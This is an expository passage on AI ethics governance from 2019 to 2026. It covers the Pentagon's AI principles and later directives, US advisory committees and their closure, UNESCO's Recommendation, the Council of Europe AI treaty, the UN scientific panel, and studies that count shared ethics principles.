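A standing ethics council would be one way to provide such a forum, but Mexico's federal government does not seem to have ever had one for AI. The subcommittee behind the 2018 guide was part of the administration and helped write its rules, and the experts who contributed did so only for that document. The National Alliance comes closer, since it brought in outsiders and worked on ethics, but it was a coalition of interested groups rather than a council the government had appointed to advise it.

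In the explanatory statement of a February 2026 bill, Senator Karina Ruiz Ruiz of the governing party, Morena, lists expert committees that governments and international organisations have set up to deal with the ethics of AI. Her examples include those of the OECD, the European Commission and Spain, but none from Mexico. She also writes that Mexico has laws on personal data, copyright and discrimination that affect AI, but no law or strategy that covers AI as a whole.

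Ruiz Ruiz's bill would regulate AI in the public and private sectors, and she wants a national strategy, duties for suppliers and penalties for misuse. The bill does not appear to have become law. The draft seems rushed, since it gives the proposed law two different titles and repeats a passage on deepfakes. She quotes the EU expert group's view that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, but doesn't mention the Chapultepec Principles, which her party's government had published weeks earlier.

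## 2019–2026: ethics principles and advisory committees in US agencies

The US government had several ethics councils for AI by 2024. The Defense Innovation Board had written ethics principles for the Pentagon, the National AI Advisory Committee advised the president, and a Homeland Security board brought together the heads of large AI companies. President Trump's second administration then abolished the Homeland Security board and merged the Defense Innovation Board into another body. The National AI Advisory Committee still exists in law because Congress created it, but it has probably not met since January 2025.

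### How the Defense Innovation Board wrote its principles

The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to get advice from leaders in business and technology. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* describes its 16 members as technologists. Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019) reports that the secretary of defense asked the board for AI principles in 2018. That year Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone footage. CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* quotes the letter in which they objected to helping with military surveillance that could have lethal results.

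The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months on the work. According to its *AI Principles*, the board held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables, whose participants included retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. More than 100 experts contributed, and the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. The board also tested its draft in a classified session and in an exercise based on realistic policy scenarios. Michael McQuade, a member, said the board had heard from people who believed no use of AI was ethical.

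This consultation was much wider than Smart Dubai's, but the board assumed that the military would use AI. It wrote that the principles were not meant to "restrict the Department's capabilities". An activist who wanted the Pentagon to give up a whole class of weapons could speak at a listening session but had little chance of changing the result. The board approved five principles and twelve recommendations at a public meeting on 31 October 2019.

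### What the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies adopted

The Pentagon accepted all five principles in February 2020 but rewrote each one. The table compares the board's wording with the wording in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Principle | The board's proposal | The Pentagon's version | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for AI systems and their outcomes | Department personnel use appropriate judgment "and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Says whose duty it is, but leaves out "outcomes" |
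| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Minimise unintended bias | Tolerates some bias and no longer mentions harm |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the systems, and outsiders to a project can audit its methods and data | "Relevant personnel" understand the systems, with the same auditing | Can include the people who operate a system |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and robustness within a well-defined domain of use | Test safety, security and effectiveness within well-defined uses | Replaces robustness with effectiveness |
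| Governable | Avoid unintended harm or disruption, and let people or automatic controls shut down a system that escalates a conflict or misbehaves | Avoid unintended consequences, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways | No longer mentions escalation, or who or what shuts the system down |

The Pentagon also changed "should" to "will" throughout, which makes its version sound firmer. If software that labels vehicles in drone footage mistook a farmer's water truck for a missile launcher, and a commander ordered a strike that killed the farmer, the board's text would make someone responsible for the death as an outcome of the AI system. The Pentagon's text makes personnel responsible for using the software, which probably has much the same effect. But an officer who followed the instructions could point out that the department had dropped the word "outcomes". The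 change to traceability is an improvement, because the board required only technical experts to understand the software, and the analyst who reads the label arguably needs to know how often it is wrong.

The principle on bias sensibly covers only "unintended" bias, since an army deliberately treats enemy soldiers differently from civilians. But none of the five principles gives the farmer's family an explanation or a remedy, and traceability benefits the department's own staff. The family would have to rely on the law of war and the military's existing procedures for investigating violations, which the board described as the foundation for its principles.

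The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published six principles for the intelligence agencies in July 2020. They cover respect for the law, transparency and accountability, objectivity and equity, human-centred development and use, security and resilience, and reliance on science and technology. A companion framework lists questions for staff to consider at each stage of a system's life. The agencies promise the public transparency only as far as security and the law allow, so a traveller whom an AI system wrongly flags as a threat may never find out. The principles put more weight on human judgment when an action could deprive someone of civil liberties. This is the most useful protection for that traveller, but she cannot check whether anyone exercised that judgment.

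### How far the Pentagon carried out its principles

In 2021 the Pentagon reaffirmed the principles, and in 2022 it published a plan with 64 tasks to put them into practice. A new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was to lead the work, while the armed services and defence agencies carried out much of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October that the department had 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

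Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that GAO found 29 of the 64 tasks still incomplete in April 2026 and that the division responsible for them had filled only three of its ten posts. A working council meant to settle problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended more attention to staffing and a formal charter for the council.

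These problems all predate the administration's new AI strategy, and some predate the administration. Finishing a task also doesn't guarantee better conduct, since one of the earliest tasks was for each part of the department to name someone to lead on responsible AI. The figures are still better evidence than the OECD's count of policy initiatives, because GAO compared the Pentagon's actions with the Pentagon's own list.

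### The principles after the 2026 directives

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that does not mention the ethical principles. The strategy, from what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026), redefines "responsible AI" to require that models give objectively truthful answers without "ideological" adjustments and that their suppliers not restrict lawful military uses. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to contracts for AI services. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also declared the days of "equitable AI" over, although "equitable" is one of the department's principles.

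The strategy conflicts most clearly with the principle on reliability. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and treats some testing and certification as obstacles to remove. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, summarise intelligence or help plan an attack, and 30 days is little time to test it for each well-defined use. Hegseth also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Because the principles rest only on a secretary's memorandum, the board could presumably waive rules based on them.

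The strategy has defenders. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) quotes an official who said the government, not companies, should decide which lawful uses to allow, and that who writes the safeguards is a separate question. That is a reasonable view of authority in a democracy. A former official thought high testing standards mattered far more than policy documents because such standards would keep bad software out of use. The same article reports that the Pentagon had halved the office overseeing the services' testing. The former official did not think this was a problem in itself, since the services do the initial testing and have their own reasons to want safe weapons.

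In June 2026 the president gave the defence and intelligence agencies a further set of instructions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a 2024 memorandum from President Biden and told agencies to bring all their AI policies into line with it. It overlaps considerably with the older principles:

- **Responsible:** commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy law.
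- **Reliable:** agencies must test AI systems and make sure they are reliable and robust, which restores a word the Pentagon had dropped in 2020.
- **Governable:** systems must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action.
- **Equitable:** nothing on unintended bias in general, but a ban on using AI to embed ideological bias.
- **Traceable:** no direct counterpart.

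The memorandum adds a rule that no company may be able to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government approves. Agencies must normally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

The principles of 2020 are probably still formally in force. Neither directive cancels them by name, and in October 2026 GAO still defined the department's approach to responsible AI as a way of carrying them out. But officials must now adapt their guidance to directives with different priorities, which also affect procurement. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that buyers received a memo that October on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The office in charge of the principles stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in August 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Super Intelligence Office (SIO),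 according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), and experts were asking it to publish as much information as its predecessor had.

On 29 January 2026 Hegseth merged the Defense Innovation Board with the 70-year-old Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) said the merger was meant to end an era of "indecisive overlapping groups". Two boards of outsiders advising on military technology probably did duplicate some work. But the Defense Innovation Board had held its AI vote in public, while the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* announced that the new board's three-day meeting in May 2026 would be closed.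 Closed meetings are normal for secret subjects and were usual at the Defense Science Board, but they would make it hard to repeat the 2019 consultation.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress required a broader committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The secretary of commerce picks its members from universities, companies, nonprofits and civil society, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the provision, *§9414 National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. The committee advises the president and the White House's AI office on subjects including competitiveness, research, jobs and ethics.

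The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the committee, announced the original members in April 2022 in *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. The chair was Miriam Vogel, who led the nonprofit EqualAI, and the vice-chair was James Manyika of Google. Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic also had people on the committee, as did the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. The committee therefore heard directly from workers' representatives, unlike the Japanese council and Dubai's board. Another member, Janet Haven, ran the institute that had housed the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society.

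The Act also required a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement. Vogel formally created it at the committee's first meeting (ExecutiveGov, 2022), but its membership was not final until April 2023 (NIST, 2023). The subcommittee produced some of the committee's most specific advice, including a recommendation that law enforcement agencies publish summaries of how they use high-risk AI. A summary could show how often officers had used face recognition software, whereas a list of systems might show only that the agency owns it. The last item in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of the committee's work, is September 2024 advice on testing police tools in the field. Such tests matter because software that matches clear passport photos very accurately may do much worse with a blurred image from a shop's camera at night.

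The full committee's advice was broader. NAIAC's (2024) summary of its own work counts 14 objectives and 24 actions in the first annual report alone. In later papers, the committee recommended better privacy protection when agencies use personal data to check for discrimination, and more authority and money for buying AI responsibly. The summary doesn't show whether agencies acted on this advice.

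On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the committee approved a report with ten priorities for the new administration. Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) puts American competitiveness and innovation first among the themes behind them. The proposals in MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump* include a campaign to teach the public about AI, full staffing for the White House's AI office, and a framework for evaluating AI models that would build on the government's existing scheme for approving cloud services. FedScoop reports that at the meeting Vogel commended the president's public commitment to AI. The committee also asked to meet with the administration, evidently trying to be useful to a government with little interest in its earlier work on civil rights.

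The approach doesn't seem to have worked. The committee's official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, lists no upcoming meetings, and nothing suggests that the committee has met since the January vote. It may also be short of members. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024) lists three-year terms for the four people added that year. If the original members also had three-year terms, those ended in spring 2025 unless the secretary reappointed them. The statute was still in force in April 2026, so the committee still legally exists, even if it is inactive.

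### The Homeland Security board

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board lasted less than a year. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Department of Homeland Security to create the board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and airports. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members in April 2024. Thirteen ran companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The rest came from government, universities, research institutes and civil rights groups.

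Critics objected that AI companies were advising on their own oversight. A chief executive has an interest in recommending precautions that the company already takes, particularly if they would be expensive for smaller rivals. The department could answer that the board had no power to make rules, and that a power company needs information from an AI system's developer to use it safely. That justifies consulting the companies, but they could have given evidence without holding most of the board's seats.

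In November 2024 the department published the framework it had developed with the board. It divides responsibility for AI in infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. If a water company uses AI to control the chemicals in drinking water, for example, the cloud provider should secure the computers, the developer should test the model for dangerous behaviour, and the water company should monitor the results and keep people in charge. The OECD's clause on shutting down harmful systems, by contrast, does not specify who should act. The framework was voluntary, and the department abolished the board before anyone could have learned much about whether companies followed it.

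On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order the same day. In March, the department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the AI board and several other committees.

### Which committees a president can close

American law distinguishes between committees that Congress requires and discretionary ones, which a president or an agency chooses to set up. An agency head can close a discretionary committee at any time, and it normally expires after two years unless the agency renews it. The Homeland Security board and the Defense Innovation Board were discretionary. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, the March 2025 closures followed a February executive order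 that required officials to find "unnecessary" advisory committees to terminate.

Only Congress can abolish a committee that a statute requires, such as the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress also exempted from the two-year limit. But under the general law on advisory committees, a committee can meet only if a designated federal official calls or approves the meeting, and the government chooses the members. An administration can therefore leave a statutory committee without members or meetings for years. This may breach the statute, but someone with standing would have to persuade a court to act. The German Ethics Council is better protected because the president of the Bundestag appoints its members and the government cannot prevent a meeting by declining to call it.

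The administration's main argument was efficiency. Reuters reported that the Homeland Security dismissals were meant to stop the "misuse of resources" and keep the department focused on national security. A former adviser to the department, writing in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), called the dismissals political and predicted that new committees would say what Trump wanted to hear. In a letter to the new secretary, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) accepted that every president has a right to choose advisers, but objected to dismissing them all with no replacements ready, saying this would delay work required by law.

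The letter has the stronger argument about the dismissals. Appointing new advisers would have been an ordinary result of an election, but an empty committee cannot give any advice, even advice the administration would welcome. The case for abolishing the AI board is better than the case for the dismissals, because critics had accused the board of serving its own members and its loss did not clearly harm the public.

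### The boards inside agencies

Officials now do most of the remaining work. According to an earlier GAO report, the White House budget office issued two new memoranda on AI after Trump revoked Biden's order. The April 2025 memorandum on using AI requires each large agency to have a chief AI officer and an AI governance board of senior officials. The Pentagon also has its responsible AI working council, while the Barrier Removal Board exists to speed things up.

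These boards have an advantage over outside advisers because their members can stop a project or change its budget. But the law on advisory committees doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, so these boards don't have to meet in public, publish minutes or balance different points of view. Their members also work for the agency whose systems they review.

The 2025 memorandum is still more useful to an individual than most of the outside councils' principles. Suppose the woman whom a benefits system confused with a debtor had applied to a federal agency. A system that largely determines such claims counts as "high-impact", so the agency must test it, assess its effects, monitor it, and give her access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. If the agency cannot do this, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. But the memorandum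 dropped a separate duty, included in its 2024 predecessor, to notify people when AI had led to a decision against them. She could therefore request human review without ever learning that a system had matched her to someone else's debts.

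## 2021–2026: UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the United Nations

The OECD's 2019 principles had the support of 42 governments, mostly in wealthy countries. UNESCO then wrote a longer text for nearly every country in the world, the Council of Europe wrote a binding treaty, and the United Nations appointed a panel of scientists. Governments readily accepted strong language when it committed them to little, but they bargained much harder over the treaty, which was still not in force in December 2026.

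### UNESCO's Recommendation

In March 2020 UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 experts to draft a recommendation on AI ethics. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they worked online because of the pandemic and had an initial version by early May. Kaushik (2021) explains in *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* that the draft then went to a special committee of technical and legal experts. Governments chose the committee's members, so officials made the final decisions, as they did at the OECD.

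The final text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), has three layers:

- **Four values:** human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful and just societies.
- **Ten principles:** proportionality and doing no harm, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, public awareness, and collaborative governance.
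- **Eleven policy areas:** impact assessment, governance, data, development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy, and health.

UNESCO's principle of proportionality goes beyond the OECD's list because it requires an organisation to justify using AI at all. A benefits office would need a good reason to automate its claims before considering whether it could explain the results. UNESCO also gave more protection to the woman whom the office's system confused with a debtor. She should be told that AI informed the decision, have access to the reasons, and be able to put her case to a member of staff who can correct it. The OECD's principles don't provide for such a member of staff.

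UNESCO also opposed the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance outright. Under the Recommendation, governments should also ensure that a human always bears ultimate responsibility, and should never give AI legal personality, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for the guidelines at UNESCO, called social scoring and mass surveillance invasive but named no country that practised them, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. The Recommendation doesn't define either use, so a government that films every street can support the clause while denying that its filming counts as mass surveillance.

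China was among the 193 countries that adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. No country signed it individually, because UNESCO's General Conference adopts such texts for all members. A government that disliked a clause could let it pass without having to carry it out. The United States had left UNESCO in 2018, so it took no part in the decision. It rejoined in 2023 and was due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

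### Mexico's readiness assessment

UNESCO's readiness assessments review a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure to show what it would need to do to follow the Recommendation. Mexico's National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence, a coalition of experts and interested groups, asked for one in June 2023. More than 250 people and organisations contributed, many through 18 discussion groups.

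UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), prepared with local partners, found that Mexico had been active in international debates on AI in 2018 but had since fallen behind similar countries. It had no national AI strategy. The assessment cites a regional index that gave Mexico 2.78 points for vision and institutions, against a Latin American average of 33.68. Mexico appeared much stronger on privacy and access to information. Its access-to-information law ranked second among 138 countries, and an autonomous institute enforced both rights, although the country had not yet achieved open government in practice.

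The assessment was useful because it identified specific gaps, whereas the OECD's review had found progress on every principle. But it had little visible effect. In 2025 Mexico abolished the institute responsible for its best results, and in early 2026 it still had no AI strategy. The alliance had been campaigning for an AI policy and helped produce the assessment, so the assessment's main recommendation, a national strategy, was unsurprising.

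### From expert committee to treaty negotiation

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In September 2019 it created a committee to study whether AI needed a new legal framework. Member states made the committee's decisions, while academics, companies and civil society groups contributed. In December 2020 the committee supported a binding treaty, and a year later it outlined what the treaty might contain.

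A new committee took over in January 2022 to negotiate the treaty. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had a mandate from EU governments, because the treaty could not conflict with the AI Act. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024.

Outsiders lost influence once treaty negotiations began. The committee admitted 68 observers from civil society and industry, but only governments and the EU could join the group that drafted the text. Officials told Hoxtell that this saved time and allowed franker discussion, since earlier positions had leaked. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) objected that the final compromises reached the full committee too late for meaningful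 debate. Those compromises settled whom the treaty would cover, the question that mattered most to the observers.

### What a party to the treaty must do

A country becomes a party by ratifying the treaty. The table lists the treaty's main duties (Council of Europe, 2024).

| Article | What each party must do | Words that leave room |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Have requirements for transparency and oversight | "adequate"; "tailored to the specific contexts and risks" |
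| 14 | Provide remedies for human rights violations, give people enough information to contest a decision, and let them complain to an authority | Remedies only where existing international obligations require them; information "where appropriate and applicable" |
| 15 | Provide procedural safeguards, and try to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI | "seek to ensure"; "as appropriate for the context" |
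| 16 | Assess and reduce risks, and consider whether to ban or suspend some uses | Each party decides which uses are incompatible with human rights |
| 24 | Report to the other parties within two years, then periodically | None |
| 26 | Set up independent oversight with enough powers and resources | None |

The treaty's principles, such as dignity, equality, privacy and reliability, add little to the OECD's list. The main additions are the last two duties in the table. A party to the treaty would have to report and to maintain an independent body that checks its compliance, whereas the OECD sends its adherents a survey.

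According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the treaty creates no new human rights. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can argue that its existing laws are enough. The report names welfare benefits as an area where AI's effects could amount to human rights violations, so the woman at the benefits office could reasonably argue that she must get enough information to contest the refusal. But the treaty doesn't guarantee that a person will look at her case again. Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed adding "human review" to Article 15, and the governments left it out.

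### Private companies and national security

The longest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to cover them unless a country opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf, partly because Congress had passed no general AI law. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom joined the United States in threatening not to sign.

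The treaty largely adopted the American position. Every party must address the risks from private companies, but it can either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare which it has chosen. Ævarsdóttir's committee called this a "significant loophole", since private companies develop and run many AI systems. In the treaty's defence, the country with the largest AI companies might not have joined a stricter one, and parties can tighten their declarations later.

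The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed declarations by three signatories as of October 2026. Norway will apply the principles to companies in full. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them. The EU will rely on the AI Act, so European companies should notice little difference. The same article could therefore oblige Norway and Ukraine to do quite different things if a private lender's system wrongly rejected an applicant in each country.

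The two sides reversed positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, reasoning that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could then not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The final text excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law. Ævarsdóttir's committee had wanted to allow exemptions only where "necessary". Without that word, an agency that scans travellers' messages need only show that its work relates to national security.

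Güzelergene, Cinar and Nayir (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, compared five reports from UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe and two EU institutions. They found shared values but "incompatible" ways of putting them into practice. For the Council of Europe, they used its preparatory work from 2020, not the treaty. They were right that the methods differ more than the values do, but "incompatible" seems too strong now that the EU is using its own law to carry out the treaty.

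### Signatures without ratifications

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and by June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including all five countries that had threatened to stay away. Of the 11 non-European states that helped negotiate it (counting the Holy See), six had not signed, including Mexico and Australia.

A signature shows that a government approves of the text and may ratify it. Until it ratifies, the state must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, and no other signatory had done so by 23 October.

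The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of more than three months. Even if four more countries had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027. Some websites wrongly describe it as already in force.

The American signature is the least informative. The Biden administration signed in 2024, mainly to set standards for how democracies use AI. The Trump administration has since opposed international regulation of AI, and nothing suggests that it will ask the Senate to ratify the treaty.

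### The Digital Cooperation Organization's principles

The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh. Its 16 members include Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Rwanda. Greece is the only member that also belongs to the OECD. The DCO's secretariat wrote the *DCO Principles for Ethical AI* (2025), building on a declaration from a 2022 summit in Riyadh. The seven principles are accountability, transparency and explainability, fairness, privacy, sustainability, human-centred development, and human autonomy and oversight.

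The document's headings closely resemble the OECD's, but its detail is often stricter. Organisations "must" obtain explicit consent before using certain personal data, and people must always be able to override an AI system. Developers should measure and report energy use and carbon emissions. AI should complement workers instead of displacing them. The document also gives cultural diversity more attention than the OECD's text does. If a system is too opaque to explain directly, its operator should at least explain the outcome.

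The similarity is weak evidence that countries outside the OECD arrived at the same values independently, because the secretariat drew on existing international texts. It didn't always use the current versions. An annex comparing definitions of AI, for example, gives the OECD's 2019 wording, which the OECD had replaced in 2023.

Despite its strict language, the document also binds nobody, so a Nigerian or Pakistani ministry that ignored the principles would not be breaking a promise. According to a disclaimer, the document is general information and its conclusions don't necessarily represent the organisation's views. The secretariat offers the principles to members as a basis for their own rules, together with a tool for evaluating AI systems.

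### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

The United Nations mostly avoided writing another list of principles. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which publishes an annual assessment of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation from an AI advisory body that the Secretary-General had appointed. The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others discuss what to do. The panel could help settle factual questions that principles leave open, such as how often a kind of system makes mistakes, but it cannot tell governments how many mistakes to tolerate.

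Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that more than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats. Three UN bodies, including UNESCO, reviewed the candidates. A draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) called for a balance of regions and sexes, and for a "closed list" that the Assembly would appoint.

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) gives the reasons for some of the votes. The United States called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to any attempt to regulate a technology that would decide economic competition. Ukraine abstained because it thought the expert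 nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest through close links to Russian state institutions, including a leading bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one person and accept the other 39. Tunisia also abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote.

The countries that voted for the panel wanted different things from it. China asked it to focus on building countries' capacity to use AI, and Iran wanted developing countries to have more say. Britain asked the members to publish rules for handling evidence and disagreement among themselves. These requests are compatible, but a government's vote for the panel is weak evidence of which AI rules it would accept.

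### Declarations in Paris and New Delhi

About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a declaration at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. They called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and gave more weight than the OECD to energy use and market concentration. The United States and Britain refused to sign, but raised different objections. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

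Both countries endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit a year later, as did China and more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration addresses trustworthy AI but concentrates on wider access to AI, skills and economic growth. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who had welcomed the OECD's principles in 2019, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. That month the United States also voted against a panel that can only publish reports. The panel will publish its findings even if the American government objects to them, whereas the declaration's initiatives are voluntary.

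## 2019–2026: studies that count the principles documents share

By the time UNESCO's members adopted their ten principles in 2021, governments, companies and charities had already published so much on AI ethics that it was hard to keep track. In *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld, who led an early comparison at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, remembers new principles arriving "in waves" in 2018. The same words kept recurring, but it was hard to tell how similar the documents were. Several teams have since tried to find out by counting the principles the documents share. Their studies show that a few principles, above all transparency and fairness, appear in most documents. The studies are much weaker evidence that the organisations behind the documents want the same things, and some of the figures change a great deal with the method.

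### How researchers count principles

Researchers collect documents, mark the passages that express a principle (a step called coding), and count how many documents contain each principle.

Ethics guidelines are hard to collect because they rarely appear in scholarly databases. Jobin and colleagues started with four web pages that listed such documents and found 27 after removing duplicates. Google searches for six English phrases, such as "ethical AI", added 28. Following up references added 17, and monitoring new publications until 23 April 2019 added another 12, for a total of 84.

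One researcher then read all the documents and attached 3,457 labels to passages, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those labels into 13 categories and merged two of them into others, leaving 11 principles. Another team might have merged more categories or fewer, so the number 11 partly reflects the researchers' judgement.

Coding makes different sentences comparable by discarding most of their content. A coder would mark transparency as present for both of the invented countries A and B, although one requires a notice to claimants and the other a technical description. Coders record only one of a principle's five parts, the value it names. Jobin and colleagues also treated "remedy" as a sign of fairness, so Country A's promise of a fresh decision could get its document marked for fairness as well, even though the heading mentions only transparency.

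### What Jobin and colleagues found

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, communication, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
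| Privacy | 47 | Personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Well-being, peace, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | Trust only |
| Sustainability | 14 | The environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity only |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the top five each appear in more than half. The ranking depends partly on how ideas are grouped into principles. Justice and fairness covers more than a dozen ideas, so a document can qualify in many ways, while the trust category includes only trust itself.

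The team found much less agreement on what the documents meant by these words. Most documents that explain why transparency matters present it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some give legal reasons or the need to win people's trust, and a few connect it with democracy. To achieve it, data protection authorities and non-profit organisations tend to propose audits, while companies mostly suggest technical solutions. On fairness, companies write much less about discrimination than about bias. The choice of word can matter because discrimination is often illegal and a biased result may not be.

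Documents that call for AI to do good differ on who should benefit: a company's customers, society, humanity or "all sentient creatures". Most of those that discuss ultimate responsibility say it should stay with humans, but one says AI itself should be held accountable in a human-like way. Some recommendations are also in tension. Developers can reduce bias by collecting larger and more varied datasets, but this is hard to combine with giving people more control over their data.

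The study also covers much more than government advice. Government agencies wrote 18 of the documents, intergovernmental or supranational organisations wrote eight, and individual companies wrote 19. The study includes Smart Dubai's principles, the German rules for driverless cars and the report of Japan's Advisory Board. The OECD's principles came out a month too late to be included. The figure of 73 out of 84 therefore reflects a mix of authors, and governments alone could agree more or less than the whole group does.

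### Later and larger counts

Fjeld's team studied 36 prominent documents and found eight themes, including privacy, accountability, safety, transparency and fairness. Fung and Etienne (2021) report in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* that the team concluded that the conversation was beginning to converge and that the themes "may represent the 'normative core'" of a principle-based approach to AI ethics, meaning a set of values that nearly everyone accepts as the starting point. The choice of prominent documents probably contributed to this result, since other drafters read and imitate them.

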